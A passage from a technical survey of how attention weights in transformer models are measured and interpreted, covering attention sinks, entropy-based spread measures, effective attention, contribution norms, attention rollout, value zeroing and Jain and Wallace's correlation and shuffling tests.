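The result for near-zero sinks seems to conflict with *Contribution Weights*, in which shrinking the sink's value made Llama's predictions worse. But the near-zero result comes from changing particular sinks in image models, whereas *Contribution Weights* changed the first token throughout most layers of a language model. A sink that has almost no effect in one head may still matter there, because many small cancellations could add up across a thousand heads.

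A sink can also be made to carry information about the input. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) changed the model only by letting the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer. The first token's vector normally hardly varies between inputs, but after this change it could be used to identify which of 500 inputs it came from, with up to 97% accuracy in one image-and-text model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Later layers also gave the first token less attention and the rest of the prompt more.

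Average scores on reasoning and comprehension tests improved, but not in proportion to the shift in attention. In Qwen3-VL, the first token's share fell by 52 percentage points, and the average score rose by 1.4 points over the best alternative method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell by only 2 points and the score rose by 3.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the size of the shift does not explain the gains, and that both the information in the sink and the redistribution of attention may matter. They chose the layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the data, which they left out of the final score.

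Changing the attention pattern itself can reduce a model's accuracy. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that process sound and video. Setting the largest entry of each sink's key vector to zero greatly reduced attention to the sinks, but accuracy fell on two benchmarks. Moving attention away from uninformative tokens does not necessarily help a model use the informative ones.

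### Sinks as signals of hallucination

Some researchers use attention to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or that the input does not support. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) calculate how much attention each token receives on average from the tokens after it. They then train a simple classifier on the highest few values from every head. This method beat other attention-based detectors in most cases when tested with four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven sets of questions and maths problems.

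The top-ranked sink was almost always in the prompt, typically the start marker. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the model's own answer, and these were important for detection. The classifier also relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, which can affect the output, though not in every layer. Binkowski and colleagues did not intervene on the sinks, so they caution that they have not shown sinks cause hallucinations.

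Their analysis also shows how sinks can mislead detectors that compare attention to the prompt with attention to the answer. These detectors assume that a model which attends more to the prompt is relying on it more. But a sink in the prompt raises the prompt's share even if the model doesn't use the rest of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the uninformative first token alone receives about 70% of attention on average, all of which goes to the prompt's share if that token counts as part of the prompt.

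### How a sink changes the measured spread

If the token with 0.6 of the weight in the eight-token example is a sink, dropping it and rescaling the rest gives weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. For the distances below, the sink is the first token in the text, seven positions back.

| Measure | With the sink | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.90 |
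| Exponential of entropy | 4.0 tokens | 5.8 tokens |
| Participation ratio | 2.6 tokens | 5.0 tokens |
| 90% count | 5 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Mean attention distance | 5.9 positions | 4.2 positions |

The participation ratio almost doubles because the largest weight is gone. The 90% count happens to stay at five, though those five tokens no longer include the sink. Mean distance falls because the sink was also the most distant token. In long texts, a sink can have a large effect on mean distance. A head at position 1,000 with 70% of its weight on the first token has a mean distance of at least 699 positions, even if it gives all its remaining weight to the current token.

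The effect on entropy follows from a simple identity. If the sink holds a share *s* of the weight, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling, then

$$H = \underbrace{-s \ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)}_{\text{sink or not}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose a head spreads its non-sink weight evenly over 100 tokens. Without a sink, the exponential of its entropy is 100. With 70% of its total weight on a sink it is 7.3, and with 90% it is 2.2, even though the head still spreads the rest evenly over the same 100 tokens. Entropy therefore depends on both how much weight is on the sink and how widely the head spreads the remainder.

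Excluding the first token can reverse a comparison between models. *Contribution Weights* reports that dropping it raises average entropy from 1.40 to 2.42 in LLaMA-1B and from 1.21 to 2.61 in LLaMA-8B. The larger model therefore appears to attend more narrowly than the smaller one with the first token included, but more widely without it.

### Ways of correcting for sinks

Dropping the sink and rescaling is the simplest correction, but it removes information about how active the head is. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

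$$z \approx (1 - s) \sum_{i \ne \text{sink}} \frac{\alpha_i}{1-s}\, v_i$$

The sum is an average over the other tokens using their rescaled weights, and $1 - s$ scales that average down. A head that puts 99% of its weight on the sink and spreads the last 1% evenly over 100 tokens would have a corrected count of 100 tokens, but it adds almost nothing to the model's computation. Reporting the sink's share alongside the corrected spread is therefore better than reporting either alone.

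Some researchers keep the sink but reduce its weight. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide which tokens should count most when a model learns from preferred and rejected answers. It gives each of the first few tokens the average weight and rescales the others to fill the remaining total. In the example, this would lower the sink from 0.6 to 0.125, and the exponential of entropy would be 6.8, compared with 5.8 if the sink were removed. This may be sensible for training, but it makes the measure of spread include a weight that the head never assigned.

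Researchers also have to decide which tokens are sinks. Su and colleagues describe one rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than, for example, 1,000 times the average. Each position's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no token can exceed this threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. A lower threshold would identify more sinks but could also exclude an informative token that many positions attend to.

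Dropping only the first token does not always remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents other sinks that form later in the text, and *One Token Is Enough* notes that the sink can move between steps in language models that revise a whole text over several steps. *Contribution Weights* handles multiple sinks by excluding every token whose vector points in almost the same direction as the start marker's (cosine similarity above 0.95). This rule does not depend on how much attention a token receives, so it is less likely to remove a token just because it is important. It would still miss sinks that do not resemble the start marker.

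Weighting attention by the size of the value vector avoids the need to choose which tokens to drop, because sinks with near-zero value vectors then contribute little to the measure. However, it does not remove sinks that have large value vectors and add nearly the same output for every input. Finding those requires changing the sink or the input and observing the effect.

### New attention designs

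Many newer models have weaker sinks, so their raw measures of spread are hard to compare with those of older models. In a standard model, the weight on the sink largely determines how active a head is. In a model with gated attention, the gate can control this instead, and the attention weights mostly describe how the head divides its attention among the other tokens. The raw entropy of a gated model may therefore be closer to the sink-corrected entropy of a standard model than to the standard model's raw entropy.

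Gates do not remove every kind of sink. In image models trained by Fesser and colleagues, gating reduced sinks with near-zero values from 0.25 per image to none, but increased sinks with full-sized values from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate channel for sharing information between all positions, and penalising attention for doing the same job, reduced the full-sized sinks to 0.53. Dropping every sink as uninformative would be less appropriate for the gated model than for the original.

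Other designs produce weights that the usual formulas cannot handle directly. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a separate weight between 0 and 1, greatly reduced attention to the first token. These weights do not have to sum to 1, so they need rescaling before an entropy can be computed, and rescaling removes the difference between a head that attends strongly to every token and one that attends weakly to all of them.

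Some designs also allow negative weights. To compute their entropy, *Integral Transformer* subtracts the lowest weight from every weight and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A token with a strongly negative weight, which may have a large effect on the output, can end up with a weight of zero. Applied to the ordinary weights in the eight-token example, the shift would also reduce the exponential of entropy from 4.0 to 2.9. Entropies computed this way are therefore not comparable with standard ones.

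Rizwan and colleagues' small models illustrate several of these problems at once. They compared standard attention with gated attention and with a hybrid, in which most layers replace attention weights with a running state of fixed size. They trained each design three times on 96-token sequences and then tested it on sequences of up to 768 tokens:

| Design | First token's share, 96 tokens | First token's share, 768 tokens | Entropy, 96 tokens | Entropy, 768 tokens | Layers with attention weights |
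|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6% | 12.6% | 1.63 | 3.76 | 8 of 8 |
| Gated | 26.1% | 10.3% | 1.40 | 3.39 | 8 of 8 |
| Hybrid | 18.3% | 7.5% | 2.25 | 4.26 | 2 of 8 |

The first token's share of attention fell as the texts got longer, as it would under an even split. But the standard model's sink strengthened relative to an even split, with the first token receiving about 30 times its even share at 96 tokens and 97 times at 768.

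The gate had much less effect than in Qiu and colleagues' models, and the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. Rizwan and colleagues think their training was too short for the gates to learn to close. The hybrid had the highest entropy but failed the task of looking up a value given earlier in the text. At 96 tokens it answered 6.0% of questions correctly, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing, so its wide attention did not reflect successful use of the context.

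The hybrid's entropy also describes only the two layers that have attention weights. The same limitation applies to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a one-million-token context, because 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-size state instead of attention weights. A measure of its attention spread would cover only the other 24 layers and leave out most of the places where the model can carry information forward from its context.

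## What the mathematics says attention weights leave out

Two attention heads can produce the same output from the same three tokens even if one attends to two of the tokens and the other to only one. Suppose the tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A head with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 outputs (0.5, 0.5), and so does a head with the weights 0, 0 and 1. Later parts of the model receive only this vector, so the difference in weights cannot affect them. A head's output therefore does not determine its attention spread.

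The softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but this makes little difference. The weights (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) also produce (0.5, 0.5), and the exponential of their entropy is 2.2 tokens for the first and 1.1 for the second.

### When several sets of weights fit

The example works because the third value vector is the average of the other two, so moving weight from the third token to the others in equal parts leaves the output unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that, once the text is long enough, different attention weights can produce the same output in every head.

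The proof compares the number of weights with the number of conditions on them. In a text of *n* tokens, a head has *n* weights per position. If value vectors have $d_v$ entries, keeping the head's output the same puts $d_v$ conditions on those weights, and keeping their sum at 1 adds one more. When *n* is greater than $d_v + 1$, the weights can therefore shift in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the output. Value vectors in BERT have 64 entries, so this is possible for any text of 66 tokens or more, and a text of 512 tokens has at least 447 such directions.

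The shifted weights must not be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so some shift is possible, but it may have to be tiny. A shift can lower a token's weight only to zero, and when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are already close to zero. So infinitely many alternatives exist, but they need not differ noticeably in spread.

More attention distributions are possible if only the final prediction has to stay the same. A two-class classifier's prediction depends on a single number, so a text of three tokens is generally enough for alternative distributions to exist. This makes it easier to find alternatives like Jain and Wallace's.

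### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They split the weights *a* of one position into a part $a^{\parallel}$, which gives zero when combined with the value vectors, and a part $a^{\perp}$ at right angles to it, which they call effective attention:

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad \sum_i a^{\parallel}_i v_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i a^{\perp}_i v_i = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

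In the three-token example, every shift that leaves the output unchanged is a multiple of (1, 1, −2). Removing this part gives both heads the same effective attention:

| | Head attending to two tokens | Head attending to one token |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Output | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Exponential of entropy | 2 tokens | 1 token |
| Lengths of the contributions | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.71 |
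| Part with no effect | 0.17, 0.17, −0.33 | −0.33, −0.33, 0.67 |
| Effective attention | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical up to 64 tokens. Beyond that, their correlation fell with length as more of the raw weight had no effect. The large weight that BERT's middle layers put on the marker between sentences disappeared from effective attention.

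In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested this more widely, using BERT models trained for five language tasks. They sorted attention matrices by visual pattern with an image classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had trained earlier. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, switching to effective attention cut the share of matrices dominated by vertical stripes, which usually come from markers, from 27.9% to 11.5%. It raised the share with blocks, which can reflect relations between words within a sentence, from 4.5% to 32.6%. The separator and punctuation lost weight in most tasks. The marker at the start of the text did not, although Brunner and colleagues had expected it to.

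Effective attention is hard to use for measuring spread. Some of its weights can be negative or greater than 1, so the entropy formula no longer applies. It also tends to look even by construction, because it has the smallest sum of squares of all the sets of weights, including those with negative values, that give the same output.

A more basic limitation is that the removed part of the weights can affect the output once the value vectors change. Suppose the first token in the example changes and its value vector becomes (0, 0). The head that attends to two tokens now outputs (0, 0.5), while the other head still outputs (0.5, 0.5). The raw weights reflect the heads' dependence on different tokens, but effective attention was the same for both before the change. Non-uniqueness therefore shows that the output does not determine the weights, not that the weights are irrelevant to which tokens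 the output depends on.

### Replies to the proof

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head produces its weights. Any alternative weights must also come from queries and keys. If keys have $d_k$ entries, the matrix of every position's scores for every token has rank at most $d_k$. Every row is therefore a linear combination of the same $d_k$ or fewer rows, so the head cannot choose each position's weights freely.

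To test how much this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on film reviews, then built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. The head could produce score matrices of rank 64 at most, and every alternative needed a higher rank. They sampled the alternatives at random, so the head may be able to produce others, and they still conclude that weights can be non-unique. Their objection is about which other weights a head could have produced, but part of the weights it did produce cancels out in its output regardless.

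They also redesigned the head so that value vectors have 512 entries instead of 64. In a trained model, this made the weights unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, without reducing accuracy on ten classification tasks.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to repair effective attention. Their "efficient attention" removes only shifts that keep the sum of the weights at 1, and they argue that the resulting weights can never be negative. A small example contradicts this. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2 and the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the method gives 0.683, 0.333 and −0.017. These weights sum to 1 and give the same output as the original weights, 0.3, but they are not valid attention weights because one is negative.

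Naim and Asher replaced raw attention weights with efficient ones in classifiers like those of 2019, and predictions on four datasets hardly changed, as the mathematics requires. They also argue that alternative weights that give the same prediction have the same efficient attention. This follows only if the alternatives also give the same output vector, but a classifier can make the same prediction from different vectors.

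### Contribution norms

Attention weights also leave out the value vectors. In the "river bank" example, "river" had the larger weight but "bank" added the longer vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore propose measuring the length, or norm, of each contribution:

$$\| \alpha_{t,i}\, f(x_i) \|$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the value vector of token *i* multiplied by the head's output matrix, which converts it into the form the head adds to a token's running vector.

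In BERT, weights and vector lengths partly cancel out for markers and punctuation. Heads that gave the separator more weight tended to have shorter vectors for it, with a correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so the weights alone do not show that BERT gives less influence to common words.

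Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word each English word translated. Matches based on contribution norms agreed with human judgement more closely than matches based on attention weights.

The correction may make less difference for ordinary tokens in newer models. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, the value vectors of tokens other than the sink have nearly the same length within a head, so ranking these tokens by weight or by contribution should give nearly the same order. The sink's vector is much shorter, but its weight is often large enough to compensate. In some of the models, the most common type of head was one in which the sink made the largest contribution more often than any other source.

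The length of a contribution also leaves out its direction. The contributions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each have length 1, but they sum to zero. Contribution norms don't remove the non-uniqueness either, since the two heads in the table above have the same output but different lengths. The two corrections can also give different results on real models. Measured by contribution norms, BERT takes little from the marker at the start of the text, but Sun and Marasović found that the marker keeps its weight in effective attention.

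### Residual connections and feedforward layers

The output of attention is only an addition to what a position already holds. The residual connection carries the position's own vector past the attention heads and adds it to their output, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of the result comes from other tokens. They divided the length of everything that came from other tokens by that length plus the length of everything that came from the token itself. The share depends heavily on which parts of the computation they include:

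| Included in the calculation | Share from other tokens, BERT | Share from other tokens, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Contribution norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Norms and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In these models, almost all the attention weight falls on other tokens, but they contribute less than a fifth of a layer's output for each token. Attention spread describes how the layer divides up that share. The rest of the output is mostly the token's own vector, which the residual connection preserves whether attention is wide or narrow.

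Context can still be important. If each of BERT's 12 layers replaced 19% of a vector with context, only about 8% of the original would remain at the end. This calculation is rough because vector lengths are not true proportions. BERT also learns by filling in missing words, and most of the tokens it sees are not missing, so it mainly has to preserve them. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT mixes in relatively more context at the missing words in its middle and later layers. Models that predict the next token at every position may also mix in more context.

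Feedforward layers process each position separately, so they cannot move information between tokens. They can still change how much each token matters, because the vector they receive already combines contributions from different tokens. Suppose one token has contributed 0.9 to an entry of this vector and another has contributed 0.2, and the feedforward layer passes on only the amount above 1. It passes on 0.1, but would pass on nothing without the smaller contribution.

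Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, estimated the size of this effect. They calculated each token's contribution before and after the feedforward layer and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two, so 0 means the ranking did not change. The average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Layer normalisation changed the rankings more, by 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. Feedforward layers tended to strengthen links between parts of the same word or phrase, such as "soap" and "opera", but the residual connection and layer normalisation around them weakened these effects.

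### Attention to a position is not attention to its word

A heatmap for a late layer might show a large weight on "river", but that weight applies to a vector that mixes "river" with other words, because each layer adds information from other positions. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of the original word remains by calculating how sensitive each vector in BERT is to each input word. The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

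In the last two layers, a position's own word was still the largest single influence on it in about 70% of cases. A simple learned transformation could also identify the original word from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. A position therefore stays recognisably linked to its word even when most of the influence on it comes from elsewhere.

A head in a late layer can draw on a lot of text even if it puts all its weight on one position, because that position may hold information from a whole paragraph.

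### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the input words. It averages the weights over the heads of each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the residual connection. Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

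Row *t* of $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the average weights that position *t* gives to each token in layer $\ell$, and row *t* of *R* holds the estimated share of each input word in the final vector at that position. Multiplying the matrices adds up every path by which a word could reach the position, counting each path as the product of its weights.

Take a two-layer model that processes "Anna she smiled", with these simplified weights. In layer 1, "she" gives 0.8 to "Anna" and 0.2 to itself, while "smiled" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "smiled" gives 0.6 to "she" and 0.4 to itself. Averaging with the identity matrix halves the weight given to other tokens:

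- After layer 1, the vector at "she" is 0.4 "Anna" and 0.6 "she".
- In layer 2, "smiled" takes 0.3 from the position of "she" and keeps 0.7 of its own vector.
- The final vector at "smiled" is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 "Anna", 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 "she" and 0.70 "smiled".

The attention weight from "smiled" to "Anna" is always zero, but rollout attributes 12% of the final vector for "smiled" to "Anna". This figure depends strongly on assuming that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. If rollout ignored the residual connection, the share would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. If attention contributed a fifth instead of half, which is closer to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the share would be about 2%.

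Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer with six layers, which they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token to see how much the prediction changed, then compared these effects with the attention scores in the last layer. They also compared the scores with gradients, in this model and in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, which had learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They included a related method, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word. The table gives the average rank correlations:

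| Method | Verb model, effect of replacing words | Verb model, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout did much better than raw attention in the verb model, but all three methods did poorly in DistilBERT. The first result shows that indirect paths matter, but it is not a good reason to trust rollout in larger models.

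In models that generate text left to right, early tokens are visible from more positions than late ones, so paths through the layers favour them. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using rollout on such models. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models to compare it with a new method, which alters attention and observes the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 and the new method 73.7. The adaptation may partly explain rollout's low score, since rollout was designed for models that classify text.

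*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) avoids the problem by making a weaker claim. It uses rollout to describe how attention weights combine across layers, and states that terms like "information flow" refer to this calculation, not to exactly what happens to the model's vectors.

### Value zeroing

Value zeroing measures what a token adds to a whole layer by running the layer without that addition. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed the method. For a target position *t* and a token *i*, it works as follows:

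1. Run the layer normally and record its output $\tilde{x}_t$.
2. Replace the value vector of token *i* with zeros in every head, but keep all queries, keys and attention weights the same.
3. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, layer normalisation and feedforward layer, to get a new output $\tilde{x}_t^{\neg i}$.
4. Calculate how far the output's direction has changed:

$$C_{t,i} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_t,\; \tilde{x}_t^{\neg i}\right)$$

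Unlike deleting the token, this does not make the softmax redistribute the token's weight. It has the same effect on the head's output as subtracting the token's contribution. The rest of the layer then determines how much the change matters.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the grammar of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". They hid the verb and checked which words each method identified as important for predicting it. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it was presumably using the word that determines it. Raw attention was worse than random scores at identifying that word, while contribution norms did much better. Adding only the residual connection and layer normalisation to the norms made BERT appear unable to use the word, but value zeroing, which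 also includes the feedforward layer, showed that it did.

This test assumes that an accurate model uses the word a grammarian would choose, so it partly measures plausibility. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. Value-zeroing scores correlated strongly with how well a separate classifier could extract the answer from each layer, and they matched the model's decisions better than the other methods' scores. All these tests used models that read the whole sentence at once, not models that generate text.

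The result of removing a value vector depends on what replaces it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method for scoring the importance of inputs makes assumptions, including about what counts as a missing input. The replacement could be zeros, an average vector or a vector from another text. If the value vectors in a head share a common direction, as they do in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing one removes both the shared part and the part specific to that token. Replacing it with an average vector would preserve the shared part.

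Rescaling can also remove useful information. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses value zeroing to trace which words shape a target word, and rescales the scores for each text to sum to 1. This makes words easier to compare, but a target that hardly depends on its context has the same total as one that depends on it heavily. Any measure of spread based on these scores would also miss this difference.

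### What a zero weight establishes

If a position gives a token zero weight in a head, the token's value vector adds nothing to that head's output at that position, however long the vector is. A very small weight has nearly the same effect. With a weight of 0.001, a value vector of length 5 adds a vector of length only 0.005.

Information from the token can still arrive indirectly. Another head in the same layer may attend to it, or an earlier layer may have copied it to a position that the head does attend to, as happened with "Anna" and "she". In the recurrent classifiers of 2019, information can also travel through the hidden states. The guarantee applies only to the given text. If a different word replaced the ignored token, its key might match the query and attract most of the weight.

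The token has no influence on a position only if every route between them is closed. In models that generate text left to right, the mask closes every route from later tokens to earlier positions because it applies in every head and layer. A mask that limits each position to a window of recent tokens still lets tokens outside the window have influence through several layers. If each position can attend to the previous 100 positions in each layer, information can travel up to 1,200 positions through 12 layers, although no single head attends that far.

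## Jain and Wallace's tests of attention as explanation

Mathematics guarantees that different attention weights can give the same output. It does not settle how far apart such weights can be in a trained model, or whether the weights the model actually uses are a poor guide to which words matter. Jain and Wallace tested both on text classifiers. They reasoned that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, two properties should hold:

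- Attention weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is.
- Different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. If they do not, they are equally plausible explanations of the same prediction.

Neither property held consistently in their recurrent classifiers.

### The classifiers and their tasks

Jain and Wallace mainly used the BiLSTM with a single attention layer described earlier, and trained a separate copy for each task. One task was to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, with 1,426 training posts. Another was to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, with about 550,000 training pairs. Other tasks were to spot tweets that mention a drug's side effects and to answer questions about news articles or short artificial stories.

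For comparison, they replaced the BiLSTM with a much simpler encoder. In this averaging model, each word's vector passes through one small layer by itself, so it contains no information about other words. Attention then averages the results. They also tested a convolutional network, which processes short windows of words and so falls between the two.

The models Jain and Wallace tested were small classifiers from 2019. None was a transformer or generated text. They limited their main conclusion to recurrent models and left tasks such as translation to future work.

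### The correlation test

For each text, the test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier and record its attention weights.
2. Calculate a gradient score for each word, which is how fast the prediction would change with a small change in that word's input. The attention weights stay fixed at their recorded values.
3. Delete each word in turn, run the classifier again, and record how much the prediction changes. This is the word's leave-one-out score.
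4. Rank the words by attention, and compare this ranking with the rankings by gradient score and by leave-one-out score.

The third step needs a measure of how far a prediction has moved. Jain and Wallace use total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all possible answers:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c} |\hat{y}_{1c} - \hat{y}_{2c}|$$

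If a classifier gives a review a 90% chance of being positive and a 10% chance of being negative, and deleting a word changes these to 70% and 30%, the TVD is 0.2. The TVD is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they assign all their probability to different classes.

The fourth step uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose "dreadful", "film" and "the" have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gradient scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on "film" and "the", so τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

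The table shows average correlations for some of the datasets. Where a cell has several values, each is for one class of text.

| Dataset | Average length | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | Averaging model, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
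| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes diagnoses | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Artificial stories, two facts needed | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Sentence pairs | 14 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, the figure is around 55%. In the averaging model, it is about 83% on both datasets.

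Weak correlations can be statistically significant. On IMDB, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was significant in at least 99% of reviews, because a review of 179 words has almost 16,000 pairs of words. Jain and Wallace therefore emphasise the size of the correlations.

The table follows the revised version of the paper. In the conference version, Jain and Wallace report 0.44 and 0.43 for the BiLSTM on IMDB, and −0.02 instead of 0.17 for the stories that need two facts. The models' accuracy on those stories also differs between the versions (0.65 and 0.48), so the models were probably not the same. The overall pattern is the same in both versions, but individual figures are approximate.

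### Why the averaging model matters

The attention layer works the same way in both models, so the difference in their results probably comes from the encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden states are the cause, because any word in the text can influence each of them.

The gradient makes this precise. With the attention weights held fixed, the effect of a small change in word *t* is

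$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \alpha_t \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right) \;\text{(averaging)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right) \;\text{(BiLSTM)}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the output function. In the averaging model, the word's own attention weight multiplies its whole gradient. In the BiLSTM, a word can influence the prediction through every hidden state, so its gradient depends on the weights of all positions. A word with little attention can have a large gradient if it strongly affects a state with a lot of attention.

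The formula also means that the averaging model's high correlations are partly built in. The same is true for leave-one-out scores, because deleting a word changes the weighted sum by $\alpha_t$ times the difference between $h_t$ and the average of the other vectors. The averaging model therefore confirms that the test can detect agreement where it has to exist, but it is not independent evidence that attention is trustworthy.

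### Unimportant words and rank correlation

Kendall's τ gives every pair of words equal influence, including pairs that hardly matter. Suppose attention and gradients rank the same five words of a 100-word text highest, in the same order, but rank the other 95 in unrelated orders. The darkest words would be the same in both heatmaps, but only 485 of the 4,950 pairs include one of the top five, so τ would be about 0.10 on average. That is close to the BiLSTM's result on 20 Newsgroups.

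Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness and give two reasons to think it does not explain their results. First, it should affect gradients and leave-one-out scores equally, yet these correlate with each other more strongly than attention does with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. The sentence pairs were the only exception. Second, attention in the averaging model correlates well with both measures. The second reason is less convincing, because in that model each word's attention weight helps to set its gradient, so the attention and gradient rankings tend to agree even on words that hardly matter.

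They also accept that agreement might be strong among the top few words, but point out that someone would have to decide how many words to count. In their talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) repeated that a long tail of unimportant words can artificially lower the correlation.

### Shuffling the weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions, keeping the hidden states fixed, and measured how much the prediction changed (the TVD). They did this 100 times per text and took the median change.

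In many texts, randomly reassigning the weights barely changed the prediction, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. A heatmap of the original weights would suggest that the prediction depended on that word.

Shuffling the attention weights does not change their entropy, participation ratio or 90% count, so the test concerns which tokens receive attention, not how widely it is spread.

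One reason for the small effect may be that the hidden states of LSTMs are highly similar to one another, as Mohankumar and colleagues found in later work. If the hidden states were identical, any set of weights would produce the same sum. Bastings and Filippova, who cite this work, also cite evidence that random weights hardly harm text classifiers, whereas a translation model becomes much worse with uniform weights. The small effect may therefore be typical of tasks that depend little on attention.

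### Searching for adversarial attention

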